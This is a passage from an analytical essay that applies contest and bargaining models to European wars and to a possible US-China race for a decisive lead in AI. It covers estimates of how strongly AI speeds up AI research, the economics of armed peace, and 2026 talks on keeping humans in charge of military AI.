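The tribes also fight harder as *m* approaches 1, because any land they win helps them win more. If two equal tribes each choose the fraction of resources to spend on fighting that maximizes their long-run income, that fraction is *m*/(2 − *m*). It is a third when *m* is 0.5, two-thirds when *m* is 0.8 and everything when *m* is 1. Each tribe's income falls from 33 to 17 and then to zero. Hirshleifer's second condition is that incomes must stay above what the contestants need to survive. If each tribe needs 20, the rivalry breaks down once *m* reaches 0.75.

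Hirshleifer's threshold of 1 is lower than the tournament's 1.6 because it marks a different point, where a lead stops shrinking by itself. The tournament's threshold is where competing stops being worthwhile for two equal rivals, each of whom spends from a budget that the last war did not affect. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyse a one-round version in which rivals also choose between arms and goods. Two sides with 50 units each can expect an income of 50/(*m* + 1), which falls as *m* rises but never reaches zero. If each needs 20 to survive, both can survive up to an *m* of 1.5.

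The one-round version also gives a poor rival a good chance. If one side has 70 units and the other 30, and *m* is 1, each puts 25 into arms, so they have even odds and the same expected income. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gains less from producing for itself and more from taking what others produce, so it puts a larger share of its resources into arms. But a side with less than a third of its opponent's resources would have to put everything into arms and would still have fewer arms than its opponent.

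### Groups whose members hold back

Hirshleifer treats each tribe as a single decision-maker. In real groups, a member who fights bears the whole risk but gets only a share of the land, so he would rather let others fight. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, added this free-riding to the model and found, contrary to Hirshleifer, that groups can keep producing and fighting even when *m* is above 1 and each member needs a high income.

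In a simplified example, two groups of ten compete for a prize of 100, which the winners share equally. Each member stands to gain only a tenth of the prize, so each group puts in 2.5*m* units instead of 25*m*. Even at an *m* of 3, each group puts in just 7.5 units to win an expected 50, so the members' reduced effort saves both groups from ruin.

Members of a group may also fight one another over the spoils. In *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, Hausken (2005) compares two groups of ten. Each member puts 180 times as much effort into fighting his own side as into fighting the other when the groups compete for a fixed prize, but nearly equal effort into each when they compete for what everyone has produced. So free-riding weakens the fight between groups much more when the prize is fixed.

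Free-riding makes the rivalry stable, but the balance can still be upset. In Hausken's later model, this becomes easier as *m* rises, and fewer groups can survive side by side. States and companies can also overcome free-riding with conscription, taxes and salaries. The better these methods work, the closer a rivalry comes to Hirshleifer's original case.

### Defeated rulers in Europe

European wars seem to have been much less decisive for kings than for Hirshleifer's tribes. The best evidence is Hoffman's count, in which no sovereign of a major western European power lost his position through foreign defeat between 1498 and 1789. A defeated king usually gave up a province and kept his crown. Austria lost Silesia, one of its richest provinces, to Prussia in the 1740s, but was strong enough to go to war for the province again in 1756. It failed to regain Silesia and still remained a great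 power.

Silesia also made Prussia richer and better able to fight, which is how one gain can make the next easier. Yet no state turned such gains into lasting control of the continent. This may be because *m* was below 1, or equally because other states joined the weaker side whenever one power grew too strong. The historical record makes it hard to distinguish the two explanations.

Poland had no such safety. Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of the country in 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three divided the rest in 1795, which ended the Polish state. For much of the century, a single deputy in the Polish parliament could block any law, including new taxes. In Hoffman's terms, Poland had a very high variable cost, while its neighbours' costs were much lower.

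Napoleon then showed that a major power could lose its ruler as well. In 1808 he made the Spanish royal family give up the throne and put his brother on it. He lost his own throne in 1814 and, after a brief return, again in 1815. Prussia lost about half its territory in 1807, but it kept its king and was fighting France again six years later. Even in the most decisive wars Europe had seen for centuries, a badly beaten state could compete again if it kept enough land and people to raise another army.

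### Whether a lead in AI could become decisive

Frontier AI would resemble Hirshleifer's tribes if a better model helped its owner build the next one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". A forum post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis examines the argument that the United States should race China to such a lead. Once AI can do AI research as well as people, its owner can run many copies at high speed, and each generation can design a stronger successor. The first country to reach that point would pull away from everyone else.

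Mateusz doubts that this could happen soon enough to justify the race, and he points out that being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to control it. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Nobody has managed to establish contact with the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have only stone-age technology and meet visitors with violence.

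These examples show the limits of power used with some restraint and for modest stakes. Nobody needs North Sentinel Island badly enough to take it by force. But a lead in weapons and ships let a few European states conquer most of the world and rule distant societies for generations. Mateusz asks only whether a country could dominate others without doing morally unacceptable harm, and a less scrupulous leader would have more options.

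An advantage for defenders could also make a lead less decisive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a contest function that favours one side even when both have the same arms. Suppose the odds favour the defender four to one when both sides make equal effort. A defender who makes half the attacker's effort then wins 67 percent of the time when *m* is 1. When *m* is 3, it wins 33 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent without the advantage. Whether AI will favour attackers or defenders therefore matters as much as the size of the lead.

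Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line, and that the leader could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They are right that passing a milestone first would not settle the contest. But the contest between Hirshleifer's tribes has no finish line either, and the larger tribe still ends up with nearly everything when *m* is above 1.

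Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up helps its competitors speed up too. The measured lags of several months support this. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. A lead in AI could last longer if it came to depend more on chips and less on ideas.

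A short lag can mean a large gap in ability if the leader is improving quickly. A follower six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's abilities if those abilities double every year, but less than 2 percent if they double every month. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that under rapid acceleration even small differences in skill could open large gaps in power, which might tempt the follower to attack before it is too late.

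### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI must help with AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index of ability by about 0.065 points. If each point made research 15 percent more productive, those 0.065 points would add about 1 percent to research effort. Research effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year recently, so 1 percent more effort should eventually bring another 1 percent of efficiency, and the cycle would sustain itself. Below 15 percent, each round would add less than the one before.

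Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey very likely overstates the gain. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4 percent.

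Other reasonable numbers would put the feedback above the threshold. The 9 percent is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 percent. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate in the paper is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would then fall to about 7 percent. The central estimate suggests that the feedback is still too weak, but that conclusion is uncertain.

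The laboratories have published other figures that point to a rapid increase in the use of AI for research:

| Company's own figure | Change | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code does not mean equally more progress |
| AI research decisions in which Claude did better than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic tested its own model |
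| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally | 100 times as high after six months | Measures use, probably from a very low starting point |
| Daily AI spending of the median OpenAI researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | Measures cost, not results |

Cunningham and colleagues collected the first three, two of them from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The last comes from an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

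Independent tests show a smaller contribution. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each further 1 percent took roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already very fast version, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and leaves the rest to people.

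Acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use 50 units of compute each, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55. Even if the second stage needed no compute, the total would still be 50, so overall efficiency could at most double. Shortages of data or of compute for experiments could also stall acceleration. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at messier work that matters more to an army or an economy.

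AI self-improvement might accelerate with little warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Once the number passes 1, small improvements build on one another, and this can happen before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid for other reasons while the number is still below 1. A research note for METR (2026), which shares two authors with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes its calibration as very loose and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

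Feedback below the threshold can still help a leader. Open models trail closed ones by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If each point makes researchers 9 percent more productive, a lead of that size would make the leader's researchers about twice as productive as the follower's. But this holds only if the follower cannot use the leader's model for its own research. To keep the advantage, a company that sells access to its best model would have to give up that revenue.

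Whether the follower stays in the rivalry then depends on decisiveness, *m*. Suppose the advantage halved the leader's cost for all its effort. This overstates the advantage, because compute would not become cheaper. With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 10, the follower would still expect to gain about 1 when *m* is 1, so it would stay in. When *m* is 1.2, it would expect to lose 5 and would leave.

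### What growing revenue shows

So far, several companies have stayed in frontier AI while their sales have grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI data that put revenue growth at around threefold a year, with Anthropic among the exceptions. This growth may not mean that the companies share a prize and that nobody has to lose.

Revenue can grow at every company even while one of them is taking over the market. Suppose two companies split a market of 20 equally. The market triples to 60 and then to 180, while the weaker company's share falls to 40 percent and then to 20 percent. Its revenue still rises from 10 to 24 to 36. If the market then stopped growing and the company's share fell to 5 percent, its revenue would drop to 9. Market shares are therefore better evidence than revenue of whether a lead is decisive, and they need to hold up after growth slows.

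Rising revenue helps meet Hirshleifer's second condition, because it can keep a weaker company above the income it needs to survive. Arbel and Tokson give some reasons why market shares might hold up. Customers care about price, speed and reliability as well as capability, so the company with the most capable model doesn't win all of them. Few AI products become more useful to each customer as more people join, an effect that helps keep users on a dominant social network. However, customers who can switch easily may move quickly to whichever model is best, which would make each round more decisive but also make it easier for the loser to recover in the next.

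Most of the prize in the argument about decisive strategic advantage also lies outside current sales. Two companies could both prosper for years before one built a system that made the other irrelevant. Revenue from today's models does not show whether they could divide that prize or how they would do it.

Revenue may even help a lead grow. A better model attracts customers, whose payments buy more compute, which helps train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates within AI companies. It is weaker than the one between the tribes because the companies still get most of their money from outside investors, so a laggard can keep spending as long as investors expect it to catch up. If they stopped expecting that, its budget could shrink even while its revenue was rising.

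## Dividing the prize instead of fighting for it

A war over a province usually leaves it worth less, so both rulers can gain by dividing it instead of fighting. Hoffman uses this idea to explain why Europeans fought one another much less after 1815 while spending more on their armies and navies.

In this extension of his tournament, two rulers or ministers pay the fixed cost and mobilise, as before, but can then negotiate. If they agree, they divide the prize and their forces stay at home. If they don't, they fight, and the winner gets a damaged prize. The forces they have raised enforce the agreement, since either side can still go to war if the other takes more than its share.

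### What each side gets

Suppose the rulers have variable costs of 1 and 1.5 and a fixed cost of 10 each, and compete for a prize of 100, of which war would destroy 30 percent. They arm to win the 70 that would remain. Their total effort is 70/(1 + 1.5), or 28, down from 40 when war destroys nothing. The stronger ruler mobilises 16.8 units and the weaker 11.2, so their chances of winning are still 60 and 40 percent. If they fight, their expected gains are 15.2 and 1.2. If they settle, they save 30, and splitting it equally raises their gains to 30.2 and 16.2.

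The rule in Hoffman's appendix is harsher on the weaker ruler. One ruler offers a share, and the other can only accept it or fight. If the stronger ruler makes the offer, he needs to give up only 28, which is what the weaker ruler could expect from a war. He keeps the other 72, including everything the two save by not fighting. The rulers could also divide the entire prize according to their chances of winning, 60 to 40.

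| | Total effort | Stronger ruler's net gain | Weaker ruler's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 28 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| Settlement, stronger ruler makes the only offer (Hoffman) | 28 | 45.2 | 1.2 |
| Settlement, saving split equally | 28 | 30.2 | 16.2 |
| Settlement, whole prize divided by chances of winning | 40 | 26 | 6 |

Effort rises back to 40 in the last row because each extra ship now increases its owner's share of 100 instead of 70. Under the other two settlements, extra ships don't increase either ruler's part of the saving.

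The rule also affects who takes part. Under Hoffman's rule, peace is worth no more to the weaker ruler than war, so he arms only if the prize is worth at least 89. If the rulers split the saving equally, a prize of 38 is enough. A ruler too weak to fight for a prize may then still arm for it, because his rival will give him part of it to keep the peace. Under Hoffman's rule, he would not arm for a prize of 100 if war would destroy more than 37.5 percent of it, and the stronger ruler would take it all.

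Armed peace is still expensive. In the example, the rulers spend 33.6 on effort and 20 on fixed costs, more than half the value of the prize, and they avoid a loss of 30. They can't skip this spending, because a ruler who came to the talks without an army could not keep his share.

### Prizes that are hard to divide

Hoffman counts glory, victory over enemies of the faith, and trade monopolies among the prizes that rulers could not share before 1815 (a shared monopoly is no longer a monopoly). All three later lost importance, which left mainly prizes that negotiators could divide. The people making the decisions had also changed. Ministers and members of parliament gained less from a victory than a king had, and after Napoleon a defeated ruler could lose his throne.

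Hoffman's evidence on glory includes a count of how often the French words for "glory" and "war" appear in the same sentence. The rate fell from 0.11 per 10,000 words in seventeenth-century texts to 0.04 in the eighteenth century and 0.02 in the nineteenth. Most of the fall came before 1800, while rulers were still fighting constantly. This fits a slow loss of interest in glory better than a sudden change in 1815.

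Rivals can sometimes settle even when the prize cannot be split. If the two rulers divide the saving equally, the weaker ruler's share is worth 43. When the prize is a single fortress, the stronger ruler could keep it and hand over that amount in money or in land elsewhere. The rulers could also draw lots, with a 40 percent chance for the weaker one. Because such arrangements are possible, Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. A payment would work less well if the prize were glory, since accepting money to stay at home would bring a king little of it.

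### Europe between 1816 and 1913

Hoffman counts the wars fought at least partly in western Europe, leaving out colonial wars and naval campaigns. He finds 115 years of war per century between 1650 and 1815, and 26 between 1816 and 1913. The first figure exceeds 100 because he counts overlapping wars separately. Military deaths fell from about 41,000 a year in the first period to 9,000 in the second.

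The decline in time spent at war is much smaller once colonial wars are included. With those wars counted, England spent 37 percent less time at war than before 1815 and France 45 percent less, compared with about three-quarters less for each when they are left out. The armed peace did not extend to the people whom Europeans conquered overseas, and rifles and steam gunboats made them easier to conquer.

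Military spending did not fall as the number of wars fell. The table shows spending in silver, excluding payments on military debt, with each country's yearly average for the 1780s set at 100. France spent about half as much as Britain in that decade.

| Years | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1789 | 100 | 100 |
| 1820–1824 | 95 | 191 |
| 1835–1844 | 86 | 266 |
| 1855–1864 | 223 | 495 |

The last row covers the end of the Crimean War and a French war against Austria in Italy, so it overstates what the two countries spent in peacetime. Hoffman estimates that, after allowing for the effect of wars, military spending by six great powers grew 1.7 percent a year between 1816 and 1913, a fivefold increase over the period.

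In the model, a smaller prize and the prospect of war damage should both reduce effort, but Hoffman argues that the cost of effort fell even more. Governments replaced a patchwork of local taxes with uniform systems and gave parliaments a say in them. These reforms raised tax revenue per head by over 62 percent on average, beyond what economic growth and the threat of war can explain. Nationalism and conscription also made soldiers cheaper. In the example, halving both rulers' variable costs would raise total effort from 28 to 56, more than the 40 they mobilised when they expected to fight for an undamaged prize.

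The model fits the period well, but Hoffman designed the extension to do so. He assumes that rulers began to bargain and consider war damage only in 1815, which he admits is an oversimplification. The figures would look much the same if the great powers had kept the peace mainly by acting together against anyone who disturbed it. The armed peace broke down in 1914, after the balance of power had begun to shift.

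### Better weapons without a war

In Hoffman's original model, nobody improves a weapon without fighting. Nineteenth-century governments could improve weapons through research instead, and fear of a rival gave them a reason to fund it. When the French navy added steam warships in the 1840s, British leaders feared an invasion and began a shipbuilding race. Both navies soon adopted the screw propeller, which gunfire was less likely to damage than a paddle wheel. The British tested it in 1845 by staging a tug-of-war between a ship with a screw and one with paddles.

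The next round began in 1858, when France started to build an armoured fleet. These ships could do little more than attack British dockyards, but the British prime minister used the fear of invasion to get a tax increase for armoured ships, better guns and stronger fortifications. In 1857, private inventors sent the British navy six proposals for protecting ships from shot, and they sent over 590 in the four and a half years after 1858.

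How much an armed peace improves weapons depends on how much of the budget leads to new ideas. In the earlier example, eight units of effort gave one chance at an innovation, so rulers who mobilised 40 units could expect to get 83 percent of the way to the best possible weapon. If all military spending counts, the 28 units of the armed peace get them 78 percent of the way. But only some of the money went on research, for which Hoffman's rough proxy is purchases of new ships, arms and equipment. These came to 6 percent of the French defence budget between 1820 and 1864. If only this part counts, rulers get 17 percent of the way.

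Hoffman thinks the truth lies between these extremes and gives much of the credit to science and engineering, which raised the limit of what was possible. If the limit rose fivefold, 17 percent of the new limit would equal 87 percent of the old one. By the First World War, infantry rifles were over ten times as deadly as eighteenth-century flintlocks, and artillery was more than a thousand times as destructive as Napoleon's best field guns. These figures measure what a weapon can do in theory. In practice, the fast-firing French field gun of 1914 was of little use against troops in trenches.

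Military spending may have encouraged innovation in food processing more than in war technology, at least in the country that spent the money. *Military Spending and Innovation* (Danzer, Danzer and Feuerbaum, 2023) examines more than 14,000 exhibits by inventors from 16 European countries at the world fairs of 1851 in London and 1876 in Philadelphia. For each additional percentage point of GDP a country spent on its military, its exhibits were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be in food processing, a strong link given that food processing made up only about 7 percent of exhibits on average. The link with war technology was weaker and less robust, and countries with high military spending did not produce more innovation overall.

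Armies needed food that would not spoil. Napoleon III offered a prize for a cheap, long-lasting substitute for butter, which led to the invention of margarine in 1869. The Prussian government bought the patent for an instant pea soup, which fed its troops in the war against France.

Danzer and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how armies bought their supplies. They usually bought food at home but often bought guns from a few international centres, such as Birmingham and Liège. A Prussian order could lead to a better gun in Belgium, which a comparison of countries would miss. The category for war technology is also broad, covering machinery in general. The study found an association, which doesn't establish whether the spending caused the innovation. It is therefore weak evidence against Hoffman's claim that the armed peace improved weapons, though it suggests that much of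 the benefit went to other industries.

### How far rivals can disarm

Rivals would save more if they also agreed to arm less. Suppose two equal rivals dispute a prize worth 100, war would destroy 30 of it, and each unit of arms costs 1. Without a limit on arms, each rival buys 17.5 units and they split the prize equally. If both kept to 5 units, each would still get half the prize and save 12.5.

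Either side might then be tempted to arm in secret and attack. Against an opponent with 5 units, it would do best to build up to about 14, which gives it a 73 percent chance of winning. It could expect 51 from the war and would spend about 9 on the extra arms, leaving 42, which is less than the 50 it gets by keeping the agreement. But if the limit were 1 unit, a surprise attack would leave 55, which is more than 50. The lowest safe limit in this example is about 2.1 units each.

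*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A state that breaks an agreement to limit arms in order to get a better bargain can expect its rival to rearm too, and this threat can hold arms down. The threat won't deter a state that expects to win outright, so each side still needs enough arms to make an attack unattractive.

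Peace is harder to keep if victory removes the rival for good. When each side arms with 17.5 units, each loses 15 in the current round by going to war, which is its half of the destruction. But the winner then holds the whole prize in every later round without having to arm. An even chance of being that winner is worth 50 per round, compared with 32.5 from the armed peace. A single later round makes up for the loss if the rivals value it almost as much as the present one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that concern for the future can therefore make rivals more willing to fight. Most European wars did not remove a great power, which may be one reason the armed peace lasted so long.

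Countries may also fail to settle on any common level of arms. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2009), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli model countries that choose their arms and then decide whether to fight. If the cost of war is moderate, there is always some risk of it. When every country arms enough to deter an attack, one can save money by arming lightly, which gives another a reason to arm for an attack. They find that credible negotiation makes peace more likely overall, but it also makes countries' arms differ more, so war becomes more likely when they cannot negotiate.

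### What rivals in AI could share

Customers can buy AI from more than one company or country, so rivals can share a market. Profits are even easier to divide, because shareholders have a claim on what a company earns. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so they recover some of what they lose when it takes customers from them. But competition law in many countries forbids rival companies from agreeing to divide up a market, so they cannot go much further by agreement.

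A developer can also share access to a model without giving away its weights. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. Its Project Glasswing gave more than 50 large organisations access, with $100 million in credits. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls the project a threat to Anthropic's rivals disguised as a precaution, and notes that OpenAI stayed outside it and proposed an alternative. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the owner can end such access at any time, so a country that depended on it would have a much less secure share than one that had received the weights or the chips.

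The United States already offers China a limited share of its chips by licensing sales of Nvidia's H200. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, acknowledged that few Chinese companies had ordered it and linked this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Offering chips can secure restraint only if the other side wants them more than it wants to be self-sufficient.

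Military superiority is much harder to share, because a lead for one government puts the other at a disadvantage. In principle, the leader could compensate the weaker government with trade or technology. But the weaker government would have to trust the leader to keep providing these once it no longer needed to.

Security is different, because both sides can have it at once. If neither plans to attack the other, each can promise not to without giving up much. Taiwan is the most difficult case. Ferguson points out that the island makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Its factories can sell to both countries, but Washington and Beijing cannot divide political control of the island. He suggests that China might not need to invade, and could instead claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to resist. *Xi meets Trump, calling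 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Trump told Xi Jinping in November that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. A statement like this may reassure Beijing, but a president can easily take it back.

### Checking and enforcing a deal

The Cold War's main arms agreements limited things that satellites could count, such as missile launchers. Data centres are the closest equivalent in AI. A frontier cluster needs so much power that it is hard to build in secret. But it is also hard to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors with access to the computers could find out, but they might also learn how the model works, so the country with the better methods would have the most to lose.

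A limit on compute weakens as training becomes more efficient every year. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict what models can do and agree on how to test them. Shared tests would help only with the models each side submits, and a government could keep a model secret.

A promise about how an army uses AI is even harder to check. From a distance, a drone that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Even an honest promise may leave humans with little control, since an officer could approve every AI recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits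 on which decisions humans must make.

In Hoffman's armed peace, each side enforces the bargain with its army. The United States and China could also enforce an agreement by cutting off supplies if the other country broke it. American companies design the most advanced chips, while China has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two elements that the electronics industry needs. This threat weakens as each country learns to do without the other's supplies, as China is trying to do with chips.

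### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi took a first step at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to a regular exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a direct line for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House said the dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

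On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the US and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, but said they would go on competing.

The presidents met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, among other subjects. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by the end of the month. The main result came the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that both presidents wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

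The Chinese account is vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry spoke of preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The American side has not said whether a human must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, most of which are harder to define.

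Trade talks have moved faster. The two countries have set up a Board of Trade to agree on tariff cuts for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. It held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the same article, the consultant George Chen says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls. This is probably partly because trade is easier to divide. Negotiators can exchange one tariff cut for another and count the soybeans sold afterwards, but they have no comparable way to measure out shares of a lead in AI.

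Neither country has agreed to limit its effort. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted the use of certain advanced chips and servers by remote access, which the export controls had still allowed. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new rules among the threats to a fragile détente, along with an unfinished tariff deal. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

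In June, before the dialogue existed, Ferguson argued for going further. He wants a détente based on AI arms control agreements like those the United States and the Soviet Union reached after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. He also expects that a calmer rivalry between the two governments today would give American AI companies, which he compares to competing mafia families, less need to behave ruthlessly.

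A leader has little reason to offer a follower more than the follower could gain by fighting. His own comparison of the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, points to this difficulty. The superpowers agreed on no limits in those years, and the treaties he admires came after the Soviet Union had built its own arsenal. American policy still aims for dominance. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

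However, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, while most estimates from 2026 put China two to eight months behind the United States in AI. If China is that close, the United States has much less time to benefit from its lead than it had in 1945, and more reason to accept limits that also bind China.

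## Shifts in power, first strikes and nuclear deterrence

An armed peace can end in war even when both sides would be better off keeping it. Fearon attributes such wars mainly to hidden information and commitment problems, and gives less weight to prizes that are hard to divide.

### Why bargains fail

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each. The first state has to make an offer without knowing whether its rival is strong, with a 60 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. A strong rival will accept 50, because it could expect no more from fighting, and a weak one will accept 20. Offering 50 secures peace and leaves the first state with 50. Offering 20 leaves it with 80 if the rival is weak but leads to war if the rival is strong, and it can expect only 30 from that war. If both types are equally likely, the lower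 offer is worth 55 on average, so the first state makes it despite an even chance of war.

A strong rival would like to prove its strength, but a weak one would make the same claims. The strong rival might convince the other side by publishing its war plans, but that would spoil the plans.

Powell doubts that hidden information explains long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows fairly well what the other can do. He also points to the British government in 1939, which became less willing to satisfy Hitler's aims as it learned more about them. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

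Powell also argues that conflict over a prize nobody can divide is really a commitment problem. Rivals could settle by drawing lots, but the loser could expect to get more by attacking than by accepting nothing, and nobody could force it to accept the result.

### When a state expects to become weaker

Suppose the prize yields an income of 10 a year, and both states value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. A declining state would win a war now with probability 0.6. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the prize permanently. The declining state's expected payoff from fighting now is 0.6 × 100 − 10, or 50.

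If it waits, its chance of winning falls by *x* next year and stays there. To keep the peace this year, its rival can offer at most the whole year's income of 10. From next year, the rival could win a war with probability 0.4 + *x*, so it will accept nothing worth less than 100 × (0.4 + *x*) − 10. This leaves the declining state at most 70 − 100*x*, which it values at 0.9 of that amount today. Waiting is therefore worth at most

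10 + 0.9 × (70 − 100*x*) = 73 − 90*x*.

This is less than 50 if *x* is greater than 23/90, or about 0.26. If the declining state expects its chance to drop from 60 percent to below about 34 percent, it prefers war now to anything its rival can credibly promise.

Powell's general condition gives the same answer. It compares the rise in what the rising state could gain by fighting, after discounting, with what both sides save by keeping the peace. The rising state could gain 30 from a war now and 30 + 100*x* from a war next year. The two sides' gains from war now add up to 80, so peace saves 20. War follows if

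0.9 × (30 + 100*x*) − 30 > 20,

which again means that *x* is greater than about 0.26.

Fearon's version leads to war much sooner because, from next year on, the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. The declining state then gets only what it could win by fighting, so waiting is worth at most 55 − 90*x* to it.

| Fall in the chance of winning | Value of war now | Most that waiting can be worth (Powell) | Value of waiting if the rising state keeps the whole saving (Fearon) |
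|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50 | 68.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 points | 50 | 64 | 46 |
| 20 points | 50 | 55 | 37 |
| 30 points | 50 | 46 | 28 |

Peace is possible under either rule if the fall is less than about 6 points, and under neither if it is more than 26. For falls between those sizes, whether peace is possible depends on how the rivals would share the saving later.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the 30-point fall came in three yearly steps of 10, waiting could be worth up to 56, and the declining state might keep the peace.

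Even with a sudden fall of 30 points, both states would gain from a permanent split of 60 to 40, since war now would give them only 50 and 30. But by next year the rising state could expect 60 from a war, so it would no longer accept 40. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would like a guarantee against this but know it would be worthless.

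A preventive war is one that a state starts to avoid being in a weaker position later. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it has no reason to fear an attack. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but with more of the region's oil it could have demanded better terms. He also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

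### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunfighters. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead.

Suppose two equal states dispute a prize of 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and whichever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time. Each can expect 55 from a surprise attack, so no peaceful split of the 100 can give both states as much as they expect from attacking first. If the first to attack won less than 60 percent of the time, an equal split would satisfy both.

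Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so its own prospects worsen at once. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept that the two are equivalent but consider the theory incomplete, because it does not show how fighting solves the problem that caused the war.

Wars caused only by the advantage of attacking first seem to be rare. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated that advantage, but Fearon notes that they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer bargains would satisfy both sides.

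### Three arms races in Europe

In *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, Stevenson (2016) compares three periods in which the continental powers rapidly built up their armies. In all three, Germany (or Prussia, before unification) had the stronger army and others were trying to catch up. Two of these arms races ended in war.

| Race | What was changing | Prospects for an attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
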